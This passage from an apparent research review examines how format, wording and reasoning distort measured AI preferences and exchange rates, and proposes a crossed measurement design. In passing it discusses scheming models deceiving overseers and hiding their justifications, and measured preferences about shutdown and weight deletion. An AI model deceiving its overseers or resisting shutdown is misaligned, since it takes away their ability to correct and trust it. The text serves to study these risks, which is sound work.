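The first ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more. The second came from 3,000 dilemmas, some of which gave the model a role as an AI system, such as monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma offers two actions, and a language model had labelled the values that support each one. When the tested model picks an action, the values supporting it get a win and the values supporting the other action get a loss. The researchers used these wins and losses to compute Elo ratings and rank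 the values. They call the dilemma answers revealed preferences, but the dilemmas are hypothetical, so both rankings rest on stated choices.

In the forced version, a model had to pick a side. In the expanded version, it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depends. The models gave one of these neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract questions, which asked them to rank two values. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked a side, while variants of a small Mistral model gave neutral answers almost every time.

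A high neutral rate on abstract questions is weak evidence that a model has no priorities. A thoughtful person asked whether privacy outranks protection, with no details of the case, might also say that it depends. Neutral answers to the dilemmas are stronger evidence, because a dilemma supplies those details.

The table shows how closely the two rankings agreed, measured by rank correlation. The last column shows whether agreement was higher in more capable models, for the 16 models with a score on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

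| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between rankings | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Two unrelated rankings of 16 values would often have a correlation of 0.26 or -0.26, so chance could explain Llama's 0.2 but not its 0.7. The link with capability is less certain, because the rank correlation of 0.58 is statistically significant but the linear correlation of 0.42 for the same models is not.

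The extra answers may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the wording of the questions may also have changed. The forced baseline reproduced the LitmusValues protocol, which includes questions about which value is "more important to uphold". The expanded questions ask which value should take priority when the two conflict. If the baseline kept the older wording, the change also brought the abstract questions closer to the dilemmas, which are all about conflicts.

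Mahajan and colleagues also tried to raise agreement by putting each model's own ranking in the system prompt and telling it to always follow the higher value. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, including all the Claude models. They note that a similar prompt in earlier work by Liu and colleagues improved agreement by about 23% with three values to rank but only about 4% with six. One possible reason is that several values can support each action and another model had assigned the labels, so a model could follow the ranking as it understood a dilemma and still appear to ignore it.

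### Why dropping neutral answers produces both results

The researchers left neutral answers out of both rankings. In the abstract questions, this probably helped. Each value was compared with 15 others, in two orders and five wordings, for a total of 150 questions per value. At the lowest neutral rate, an average of about 78 of those still count, all of them questions where the model chose a side without being forced to. The excluded answers are mostly close calls that a forced format would have decided by bias. Because each pair appeared in both orders, a simple position bias should already have cancelled out, so the harmful biases probably depended on the content, such as a lean towards the nobler-sounding value.

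In the dilemmas, the same rule can leave too few answers to rank 16 values. If a model gives neutral answers 99% of the time, only about 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas remain. Elo ratings start from the same score and move with each win or loss, so a value that appears in only one or two of those dilemmas has a nearly arbitrary rank. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with neutral rates above 99%, but a rate of 90% causes a milder form of the same problem. The fall to zero therefore doesn't show that a model's abstract ranking fails to predict its choices, because it could also occur if the two agreed well but most of the dilemmas had been dropped.

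Dropping neutral answers also distorts the size of a preference, even with plenty of data. Suppose a model answers "equal" whenever the difference between its two utility draws is smaller than a threshold δ. If Δ is the true gap between x and y and the combined spread is 1, then

P(x) = Φ(Δ − δ) and P(y) = Φ(−Δ − δ)

and the rest of the replies are neutral. The table uses a threshold of 1. It compares the gap that a researcher would infer after dropping the neutral replies with the gap after counting each one as half a vote for each option.

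| True gap | Picks x | Picks y | Neutral | Gap if neutrals dropped | Gap if neutrals count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 11% | 67% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 50% | 2% | 48% | 1.71 | 0.64 |

Dropping the neutral replies nearly doubles each gap, and counting them as half votes cuts it by more than a third. Neither treatment changes the order. Exchange rates from fitted curves should also stay fairly stable, because they divide one gap by another and both treatments change all the gaps by similar factors. But either treatment can distort comparisons of how strongly two models hold the same preference, because models differ so much in how often they decline.

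It is better to estimate the threshold along with the gap. In the second row, the shares of 31% and 7% correspond to −0.5 and −1.5 on the bell curve. The gap is half the difference between these figures, or 0.5, and the threshold is half their sum with the sign reversed, or 1. This works for "equal" but not for "it depends", which a model might answer when it strongly prefers one option in some circumstances and the other option in different circumstances. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

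### Forced formats and apparent cultural values

A survey that makes a model agree or disagree with every statement records a position even where the model has none. The average of these positions will be closer to some countries' averages than to others, and a researcher could report that the model shares those countries' values. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell reversed the scale or changed the answer format, the answers shifted enough that the format could determine which country a model seems to resemble.

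Models' exchange rates between lives in different countries also look like cultural values. Khan and colleagues failed to replicate these rates when they allowed indifference as an answer, which is the most direct evidence that the forced format contributed to them. This does not establish that the models value all lives equally, because a model that favours one country but was trained not to admit it would also choose the neutral answer.

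Researchers could check this by making the options unequal. An indifferent model should answer "equal" to one life against one life, but pick the larger group when the numbers are 1 and 100. If it still answers "equal", it is declining to compare them, and neither the forced rate nor the neutral answers measure how much it values the lives.

### An option to do neither

Some designs let the model reject both options, which gives the utility scale a meaningful zero. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, used such a design to test whether a model's view of its users changes what it prefers to do for them. They trained four copies of Qwen3 32B on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. The documents described mostly generous users for one copy, mostly exploitative users for another, and self-interested or task-focused users for the other two.

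They then adapted the task-choice design of Wang and colleagues, in which a model picks one of two tasks and must complete it. Half of the 60 tasks were creative and half were tedious. Each had versions that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody, and another version that let the model choose freely. The model could also opt out, and the researchers fixed the utility of opting out at zero. They presented every pair in both orders and fitted separate terms for position and tedium.

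If a model can only choose between tasks, its choices cannot show whether training made it less keen on all of them by the same amount. If it can also opt out, and the utility of opting out is set to zero, a positive utility means the model would rather do the task than opt out, and a general loss of enthusiasm lowers every utility. Kumar and colleagues found that utilities fell for every beneficiary in all four trained copies. This could also mean that the trained copies had come to like opting out more, because only the difference in utility between a task and opting out can be measured.

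The preference for helping the user over others also weakened. The table gives the difference in utility for the original model and the copy trained on exploitative users. The percentages are the corresponding chances of picking the user's task when position and tedium are equal.

| Helping the user instead of | Original model | Trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| A third party | 1.57 (83%) | 0.15 (54%) |
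| The model itself | 2.82 (94%) | 0.90 (71%) |
| Nobody | 2.94 (95%) | 1.40 (80%) |

The trained copy kept 10% of the first difference, 32% of the second and 48% of the third. Noisier choices alone would have shrunk every difference by about the same factor, so training seems to have changed the model's priorities as well. Kumar and colleagues report a less clean pattern in a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B.

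An opt-out shows whether a model considers an outcome worth having. Unlike a neutral answer, it can't reveal indifference between two tasks that are both better than nothing. Claims about scheming need a baseline like the one an opt-out provides, because the value of protecting a goal and the disadvantages of deceiving are both measured against what would happen if the model did not deceive.

### One-token and reasoned answers

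Most of the exchange rates for lives come from single-letter answers. This format takes little compute, and where a developer exposes the probability of each letter, a researcher can measure the model's preference directly instead of estimating it from many replies, as Kumar and colleagues did. These probabilities can be unstable. The pseudonymous critic who had rerun the *Utility Engineering* code gave GPT-4o mini a choice between $30 and a saved life. Some runs gave about 60% to the money and others about 90% to the life, and the model stayed in one state for several calls at a time. The paper's first author tried the same question and got more than 95% for the life.

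A single-letter answer also leaves a model no room to reason. Trhlik and colleagues let models reason first because they thought a one-token answer would keep the models from engaging with the surrounding task. They also ran both experiments with one-token answers and report the same qualitative patterns. The size of the effects differed for at least one model, Qwen3 30B, whose exchange rates varied much more across contexts when it reasoned.

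Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the differences in how much models value different lives. *Utility Engineering*'s first author wrote online that adding reasoning brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", but gave no figures. He compared the results without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and argued that models still have utilities in a meaningful sense. In his view, how good an outcome seems to a model depends on how much computation it can use to consider it.

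The formula for exchange rates allows two explanations for such a shift. In the earlier example, a gap of 1.15 and a slope of 0.5 gave a rate of ten to one. If reasoning cuts the gap to 0.29, the rate falls to about 1.8. The rate also falls to about 1.8 if reasoning leaves the gap at 1.15 but raises the slope to 2, so that the number of lives counts for four times as much. In the first case, most of the preference for one country has gone. In the second, the preference is as strong as before and would still decide choices between equal groups. Publishing the fitted slopes with and without reasoning would show which happened.

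### Whether reasoning reveals a preference

Some evidence suggests that answers given after reasoning are closer to a real preference. Reasoning models have smaller position biases, and reasoning made models' choices between gambles conflict less often with the prices they gave them. In most of the models tested, reasoning also made choices follow the quality of an outcome more consistently. One would expect these improvements if quick answers contained errors that reasoning corrects.

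But reasoning could also make answers steadier by supplying a rule that is easy to defend. A model that has just written that every life has equal worth is unlikely to pick the smaller group in its next line, whatever would otherwise have swayed it, so the rate of choosing the larger group would move to one. Mantas Mazeika, first author of *Utility Engineering*, noticed something similar in a few examples, where models that were evenly split between two options justified their pick when they had to explain it, instead of admitting indifference. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning also moved towards a favoured answer when it estimated giraffe spots in the experiment by Betley and colleagues.

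Part of the reasoning that Trhlik and colleagues collected seems to come too late to affect the decision. Models writing a news article chose a winner around the midpoint of their reasoning, so the second half could only support a choice they had already made. In the neutral version and the vlog script, the verdict came in the final third. The neutral version also produced the most hedged language, although it had no audience. Order effects remained even with reasoning, and only about 80% of the country choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the options.

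One way to test the two explanations is to interrupt the reasoning at several points and ask for the answer each time. A gradual shift in preference as the model considers more facts would support correction, while a jump as soon as the text states a principle such as equal worth would support the constraint. Another test is to use outcomes where neither choice is easier to defend, such as a kayak and a sum of money. If reasoning still made the answers more consistent, the gain could not come from choosing the more defensible one.

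A model that answers by looking for a defensible position could still reveal how it will behave, if it reasons the same way before it acts. A model that deceives strategically would probably work through the decision first, so a reasoned answer to a questionnaire matches the format of that situation better than a one-token measurement of its goal. However, the questionnaire invites the model to justify itself to a reader, and a model planning to deceive its overseers would have a reason to hide its real justification from them.

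## Dividing the variation among prompt, format and content

Researchers have measured the effects of context, framing and reasoning on different scales, such as ratios of exchange rates for context and percentage points for framing. The figures also come from different models and different outcomes, so we can't tell from them which effect is largest or how the effects combine. To find that out, a researcher has to vary all three in one experiment and divide the total variation among its causes.

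### A crossed design

Suppose a researcher measures the exchange rate between money and each of 20 goods, such as a life saved in Kenya or a restored river. The good is the content of the question. The researcher asks about each good in every combination of paraphrase, option order, gain or loss frame, response format and deployment context. Statisticians call this a crossed design.

The quantity to analyse is the logarithm of the exchange rate, because changing the prompt usually multiplies the rate. On a log scale, doubling and halving a rate are equal moves in opposite directions (+0.69 and −0.69). The size of a move is also the same whether the rate is in dollars per life or lives per dollar.

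With only paraphrase and format included, to keep it short, the log rate for good c in paraphrase p and format f is

log rate = m + C(c) + P(p) + F(f) + CP(c,p) + CF(c,f) + PF(p,f) + e

Here m is the overall average, and C is how far a good's rate lies from m. P and F are the shifts that a paraphrase or format gives to every good equally, and PF is a further equal shift from a particular pairing of paraphrase and format. CP and CF are interactions, the shifts that a paraphrase or format gives to one good only. The residual e holds everything else, including sampling noise. The variance of each term is called its variance component. Including order, frame and context would add more terms of the same kinds.

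*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns that a naive decomposition treats noisy averages as if they were exact. If each log rate has a standard error of 0.3, for example, noise adds 0.09 to the variance that appears to come from interactions. Researchers can estimate this noise and subtract it if they repeat each combination of prompt, format and content.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

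Suppose a model's forced choices imply a price of $5 million for a life and $1 million for a restored forest. If asking the model to state an amount instead halves both prices, the life is still worth five forests. The format has shifted both log prices equally, so the shift cancels when the researcher compares the goods. If asking for an amount halves only the price of the life, the life is worth 2.5 forests, and the tradeoff has changed because content and format interact.

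The same holds for the inequality that predicts deception. If a format doubles the measured values of the goal, the cost of deceiving and the loss from being caught, both sides double and the prediction stays the same. If it doubles only the goal's value, a G of 4 becomes 8, which passes the threshold of 5 and reverses the prediction. A shift common to all three values still distorts the comparison when the researcher measures the goal in one format and the penalty in another.

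An interaction can be large without changing the order of any goods. Suppose that forced choices give rates of 2, 4 and 8 for three goods against a reference good, and stated amounts give 10, 100 and 1,000. The two rankings have a correlation of 1, and so do the log rates, yet the rates differ by factors of 5, 25 and 125. A utility curve less than a third as steep in one format would produce all of these differences by multiplying every log rate by 3.3. A high correlation between rankings is therefore weak evidence that the magnitudes agree, which is how Trhlik and colleagues could find stable rankings alongside unstable exchange rates.

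### The generalizability coefficient

The generalizability coefficient condenses the components into one number, the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects content:

generalizability = content variance / (content variance + error variance)

This method comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 to judge how far a test score depends on the particular test. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essay grading. The aim there is to measure writers, so essay tasks and raters count as sources of error, because a writer's grade should not depend on which task or rater they were given. The researcher first estimates the variance components, then uses them to project how reliable other designs would be.

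For exchange rates, the error comes from the interactions with content and the residual. Averaging over more prompts reduces each part at a different speed:

error variance = CP variance / number of paraphrases + CF variance / number of formats + residual variance / number of prompts

The number of prompts is the number of paraphrases times the number of formats. In an invented example, the variance is 1.0 for content, 0.2 for the content-by-paraphrase interaction, 0.4 for the content-by-format interaction and 0.1 for the residual. The last column of the table converts the error into the factor by which a measured rate typically differs from the true rate, taken as one standard deviation on the log scale.

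| Paraphrases | Formats | Error variance | Coefficient | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.59 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 1 | 0.460 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| No limit | 1 | 0.400 | 0.71 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 4 | 0.325 | 0.75 | 1.8 times |
| 5 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.87 | 1.5 times |

The coefficient can't exceed 0.71 if the researcher writes every paraphrase in a single format, however many there are, because they all share the same format error. Writing one paraphrase in each of four formats raises the coefficient above 0.71 with only four prompts. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, on logged counts, to work out whether an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend needs more repeated queries, more models or both.

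The coefficient also depends on which goods the researcher includes. If the goods ranged from a kayak to a cure for cancer and content had a variance of 9, a single prompt would give a coefficient of 0.93, but each rate would still typically be off by a factor of 2.3. A researcher can therefore raise the coefficient by adding easy comparisons, without measuring any rate more accurately. A study of tradeoff magnitudes should also report the typical error, and calculate the coefficient separately for groups of similar goods, such as lives in different countries.

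The analysis above uses relative reliability, which ignores common shifts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes it from absolute reliability, which counts them as error. If format also had a main effect of 0.3 in the invented example, the absolute coefficient would be 0.50 for one prompt and 0.82 for five paraphrases in four formats. The absolute coefficient is the right one when a researcher compares a price with a fixed threshold, for example to test whether a model would give up $3 million for a life.

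### Measured components for preferences and values

No published study seems to divide the variation in models' tradeoff magnitudes in this way. The closest is a preprint that Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, wrote as sole author during a research sprint. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes that bear on a model's welfare, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations and human oversight. He used five formats:

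- a forced choice in the wording of *Utility Engineering*
- two tests in which the model collects points until the attached cost becomes too severe, one describing the severity in numbers and the other in words
- a direct request for an exchange rate
- a request to predict the model's own next choice

He collected five replicates of every combination. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, left too many gaps, so the decomposition covers five.

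| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Residual across replicates | 31.1% |
| Outcome by format | 29.7% |
| Outcome by format by model | 18.6% |
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Outcome by model | 2.7% |

Hung's main result is that 87.6% of what distinguishes one model's preferences from another's depends on the format. That figure is the 18.6% divided by the sum of 18.6% and 2.7%. The same calculation on simulated data with no format effect averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so noise can't explain the result. Removing any one model or format left the figure between 78% and 93%.

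From the same components, he calculates a generalizability coefficient of 0.348 for five formats and five replicates, and 0.051 for one format and one replicate. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. These coefficients concern differences between models. A researcher who asks how strongly one particular model prefers one outcome to another also cares about preferences that all models share, so the 17.9% counts as content and the 29.7% as error. The coefficient is then 0.65 for five formats and 0.27 for a single format with five replicates, and about 11 formats would reach 0.80. Even so, the two format terms together are more than twice as large as the two content terms.

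The projected number of formats assumes that new ones would differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differ from each other. But the old formats fell into clusters. Scores from the forced choice and from the model's prediction of its own choice correlated at 0.99, and scores from the two point-collecting tests correlated at 0.86. The forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical version of the point-collecting test and at −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write part of the verbal test himself, so he can't rule out that the negative correlation comes from a mistake in the direction of the scale. A variant of an existing format would add little, whichever calculation the researcher uses.

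Some of the disagreement may also be legitimate, because asking which of two states a model prefers is different from asking how severe a penalty must be before it stops collecting points. Each format had only one wording, so the format's share of the variation includes any effect of the wording. The prompts also had no surrounding task, so the results don't show the effect of deployment context.

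Hung's scores don't measure magnitudes, because he standardised them within each model and format to put utilities, switching points and log rates on one scale. Standardising the log rates in the earlier example would give 2, 4 and 8 the same scores as 10, 100 and 1,000. The one format in which models had to state a magnitude worked badly. Only 71.9% of its replies were usable, Claude gave an exchange rate of exactly zero on every scored item, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 96%.

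The reliability of comparisons between models varied widely by outcome, with a coefficient of 0.89 for human oversight, 0.31 for shutdown and zero for deletion of the model's weights. Shutdown and weight deletion are close to the self-preservation goals that matter in claims about scheming. A coefficient of zero can mean that the differences between models depend on the format, or that the models all have similar preferences about the outcome. For weight deletion, the first explanation is more likely, because that outcome had the largest interaction between model and format of all 15.

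### Values and opinions, where the shifts differ in kind

Other recent studies divide up the variation in answers about politics, culture and personality, but they differ in what they count as error. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The test places respondents on an economic scale and a social scale, each from −10 to +10, based on their answers to 62 statements. The researchers varied language, instructions, answer keys, option order and other features, and told the models to adopt political personas.

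Language often moved a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, making it one of the most influential factors, but it rarely changed where the personas stood relative to each other. A model told to be a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner of the map than to the opposite one in all 14 languages. Language mostly shifted the personas' scores together, so it matters much more for measuring a model's exact coordinates than for comparing personas.

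A full design would have needed 134,400 combinations for each persona, so Debevc and colleagues tested 300 per persona at each of three levels of numerical precision. They chose the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the sample evenly over the levels of every factor. This method can estimate main effects with relatively few tests but, as they acknowledge, can't identify every interaction. Researchers need the interactions to know whether tradeoffs stay the same when the prompt changes.

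They also found that prompt variance depends on the sampling temperature. At low temperatures, the larger models' total uncertainty stayed roughly flat, but more of it came from sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Variance components estimated at temperature 0 are therefore not comparable with those estimated at temperature 1.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used a fully crossed design to give two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, with reasoning switched off. They combined five personas, five wordings of each persona, five task instructions, five wordings of each item and five sets of option symbols, giving 3,125 prompts per item. On the main questionnaire, answers to equivalent prompts, which varied only in the last four components, differed on average by between half a step and a full step on a five-point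 scale. In most models, the instructions and option symbols changed the answers more than paraphrases did. For many items, even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the last four components together explained more variation than the choice of persona.

That comparison uses main effects only. If a set of symbols raises every persona's answer by the same amount, the shift counts entirely as an artifact, even though the differences between personas stay the same. If it raises some personas' answers and lowers others', the distortion counts as unexplained variation. So the artifact share doesn't measure how much the prompts distort comparisons between personas, and those comparisons may be unreliable even when the share is low.

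Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international value surveys. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation of answers across random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, then divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), and its median was 0.87.

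The ratio makes the noise look larger than it is because it uses standard deviations rather than variances. For the median pair, a ratio of 0.87 means that the noise variance is at most 0.76 times the variance between models, so content accounts for at least 57% of the total variance. Signal can exceed noise even when the ratio is slightly above 1. The ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are too low, though, because the researchers could not vary the random seed and recorded its sampling noise as zero.

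These studies mostly tested small or superseded models, and newer ones may do better. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) had four models classify messages from economics experiments, for instance as promises or empty talk. Changes in formatting, framing and wording had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's accuracy. They did affect the open Qwen models, but a change that helped in one case hurt in another. Because of this interaction, a researcher can't correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount for each wording. The task also had answers that human annotators agreed on, whereas questions about exchange rates between lives have no such answers.

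### Prompts as samples and tests as counts

The coefficient treats the chosen paraphrases as a random sample of all those a researcher might have used, but researchers usually write or pick them by hand. Paraphrasing will seem to have little effect if the five sentences chosen are nearly identical, and a large one if a single sentence is odd. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the variants they chose. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to get around a model's refusals. When they went back to the survey's original wording, the median noise ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

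*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires paraphrases to be interchangeable and to measure the same thing, with the answer format and level of reasoning held constant. It treats temperature and scoring method as fixed choices. Adding paraphrases doesn't average away the effects of these choices, so a researcher has to repeat the study under other settings or report how much the result changes. Gain and loss framing is also a fixed choice, because its two versions aren't a sample from a larger set. Response formats fall between paraphrases and fixed choices. The 0.87 in the invented example holds only if the four formats are typical of those researchers might reasonably use.

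A count of significant tests doesn't measure how much of the variance a factor accounts for. Collecting more replies makes smaller shifts significant, so the count rises while the variance due to the factor stays the same. Debevc and colleagues tested 5,400 configurations per model and found almost every factor significant, so they report effects in points on the scale. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, 37% of tests were significant for context and 10% for paraphrase, but this doesn't show that context accounts for 3.7 times as much variation. Partial eta-squared, a common measure of effect size, has a related flaw. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025) points out that it includes the residual variance in its denominator, so a model with noisier replies gets a lower value even if the prompt moves its answers just as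 far.

Trhlik and colleagues' exchange rates allow a rough estimate of the variance between contexts. If log rates follow a bell curve across contexts, a typical factor of 2.47 between the highest and lowest of five implies a standard deviation of about 0.4, or a variance of 0.16. Most of that is probably not sampling noise. But they report no variance between goods to compare it with, and their rates are ratios of utilities.

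### The missing study

A study to settle the question could use 20 goods, each priced in money. Some should be close in value, such as lives in different countries. Others should be outcomes a model might choose for itself, such as keeping its present values through retraining. A prompt that makes the model give money less weight would then shift every log price in roughly the same direction, and the shift would mostly cancel in comparisons between goods.

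The researcher would cross the goods with:

- five paraphrases, drawn at random from a large pool that people had checked for changes of meaning
- gain and loss frames with the same final outcomes
- four deployment contexts, including one with no surrounding task
- four formats: a forced choice, a choice that allows "equal" as an answer, a forced choice after reasoning, and a stated amount

The choice formats would appear in both option orders, and the fit would include a position term so that averaging over the orders wouldn't shrink the gaps. A format that asks the model to state an amount has no options to reorder.

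If each choice curve used eight amounts and five replies per amount, the choice formats would take 192,000 replies per model. Ten replies for each stated amount would add 8,000. The total of 200,000 is less than the 248,500 choices that each model made for *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, so collecting this many replies is feasible. The researcher could measure the noise by splitting the replies behind each price in half and estimating the price from each half.

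The results should include every component that involves content, the typical error for a single prompt, and the coefficient for each group of similar goods. It would also help to separate interactions that reverse the order of goods from those that only stretch the log rates, as in the example of 2, 4 and 8. Stretching changes the magnitudes but keeps the ranking.

Some curves will give no price, because the model accepts every amount or refuses them all. Dropping those cells would make the measurement look more reliable than it is, since they are most likely to occur where the model's answers depend least on the amount. If the model still prefers the good at the highest sum, the researcher can record the price as above that sum and fit the components with that bound. If the model's answers don't change with the amount, there is no price to bound, so the researcher should report how often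 that happens alongside the components.

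## Stated tradeoffs compared with what models do

A model could state the same exchange rate in every wording and response format and still not follow it when it acts, so researchers also need to compare its stated tradeoffs with its behaviour.

Tests of a model's values differ in how much the model's choice affects what happens next. If a model seems to value animal welfare, a researcher can ask it the abstract question of whether animal welfare matters more than electoral politics. The researcher can also describe a donor with $1,000 and ask whether the money should go to an animal charity or a political campaign, which adds detail, but no money moves. In a third test, the model chooses whether to write an appeal for the charity or for the campaign, and then writes it. In a fourth, the model has a wallet and a payment tool, and the researcher counts how often it tries to send money to each.

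### What counts as a revealed preference

In economics, a revealed preference is inferred from what people buy or do, while a stated preference is one they report. The two often differ, partly because people give up nothing by answering a survey. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to three models that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten paraphrases. They then described specific situations in which the same principle applied, changed one detail at a time, and counted the models' choices as revealed preferences.

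The researchers measured the difference between the share of answers that favour a principle in general and the share that follow it in specific situations. The difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 a complete reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so they left it out. Some of the difference is probably noise, because it can't be negative and the general share comes from only about ten answers. If a model's true share were one half in both cases, and each estimate came from ten independent answers, the average difference would still be about 0.18.

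A difference between what a model says and what it does is also not always an inconsistency. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one life to save five, and it made a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people, it kept the car on course, which Gu and colleagues counted as a departure from its principle. But someone can consistently accept one death to save five and refuse to accept two. Read as a tradeoff, the answers put the model's exchange rate between 2.5 and 5 lives saved per life taken.

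In another case, the general question was whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the specific version, the model was told that it was a man named Peter and asked which of two women he liked. Different answers are not surprising, because the specific version is a request to play a character rather than a question about human behaviour.

Wang and colleagues use "revealed behaviour" only for choices whose consequences the model faces, which excludes answers to hypothetical trolley problems. Their design follows the logic of experiments in which people receive whatever they choose, and so do best by choosing what they want. If they are right, most published evidence on revealed preferences in models, including the dilemmas in *Mind the Gap*, consists of answers to more detailed questionnaires.

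Their distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate whether a choice has consequences from whether the model has reason to expect them. A model that can't tell a payment is simulated will presumably act as it would with real money, and a real payment might not affect its choice at all if it believes the payment is fictional. The model's expectation matters more for predicting its behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often recognise evaluations, and a model that recognises a simulated office as a test has about as little reason to expect real consequences as one reading a trolley problem.

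### Stated and fitted ratios in the same task

A clean comparison needs a stated exchange rate and an inferred one from the same kind of decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) obtained both for medical diagnosis. They gave models information about patients who might have structural heart disease or diabetes, and about feverish or crying children. In one prompt, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers used these probabilities and decisions to estimate how heavily the model weighed a missed illness and a deferral, each relative to a false alarm. They also asked each model to state these ratios.

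The ratio determines how likely an illness must be before the model should diagnose it. If a missed illness is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, and the model can't defer, it minimises expected harm by diagnosing whenever the probability of illness is above 1/(1 + *r*). A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a ratio of 3 gives 25%. A model that states a ratio of 9 but acts on a ratio of 3 would send home a patient with a 15% chance of illness, even though its stated ratio calls for a diagnosis.

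Yamin and colleagues then checked how often each set of ratios, combined with the model's probabilities, predicted its actual decision.

| Model | Stated ratios | Stated ratios, asked case by case | Fitted ratios | Fitted ratios, own probability added to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
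| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

With three possible decisions, a random guess would be right a third of the time, so the stated ratios of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than guessing. The fitted ratios have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match the decisions, but the gap in accuracy is still large for every model except Llama 4 Scout, whose decisions neither set of ratios described well. Every model's stated ratios gave missed illnesses more weight, relative to false alarms, than its decisions implied.

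The inferred ratios also have a weakness, shown in the last column of the table. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the decision prompt, the fitted ratios changed substantially. Models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. The estimate contained no new medical information, since the same model had produced it from the same record. They also found that some models deferred nearly every case under the original prompt, which gives little evidence of how those models weigh one kind of error against the other.

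Stating a ratio in the prompt did not reliably make models follow it. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the specified ratio, but some stopped short and some overshot. GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

Games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated preferences from standard one-off elicitation tasks and from choices in strategic games. The elicitation tasks implied more concern for the partner's payoff than the games did. Every model also put a high weight on the environment in the elicitation tasks and a substantially lower one in the games. The weight on inequality was close to zero in both.

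In the medical cases and the games, the answers models gave when asked directly were more cautious or more generous than their behavior. One possible reason is that direct questions lead models to give the answer that sounds most responsible, but two sets of experiments are not enough to establish a general rule.

A gap between answers and behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing how far two sets of answers would differ. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the dispositions in models' choices with the same models' explicit answers. It cites Rozen and colleagues (2025), who found that the apparent coherence of a model's values depended strongly on the method of elicitation. In Hung's experiment, the forced choice and the numerical points test correlated at only 0.01, even though both were questionnaires. A disagreement between a model's answers and its actions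 may therefore be the ordinary disagreement between any two prompts. To show that acting itself makes a difference, a researcher has to find a gap larger than the one between two equally different ways of asking.

### Tasks that models had to carry out

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence from choices that models then had to carry out. In one experiment, a model chose between a task and a version twice as long, then did the one it picked. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. This tedium aversion was greater in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58, which was not statistically significant, among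 the nine that did not reason.

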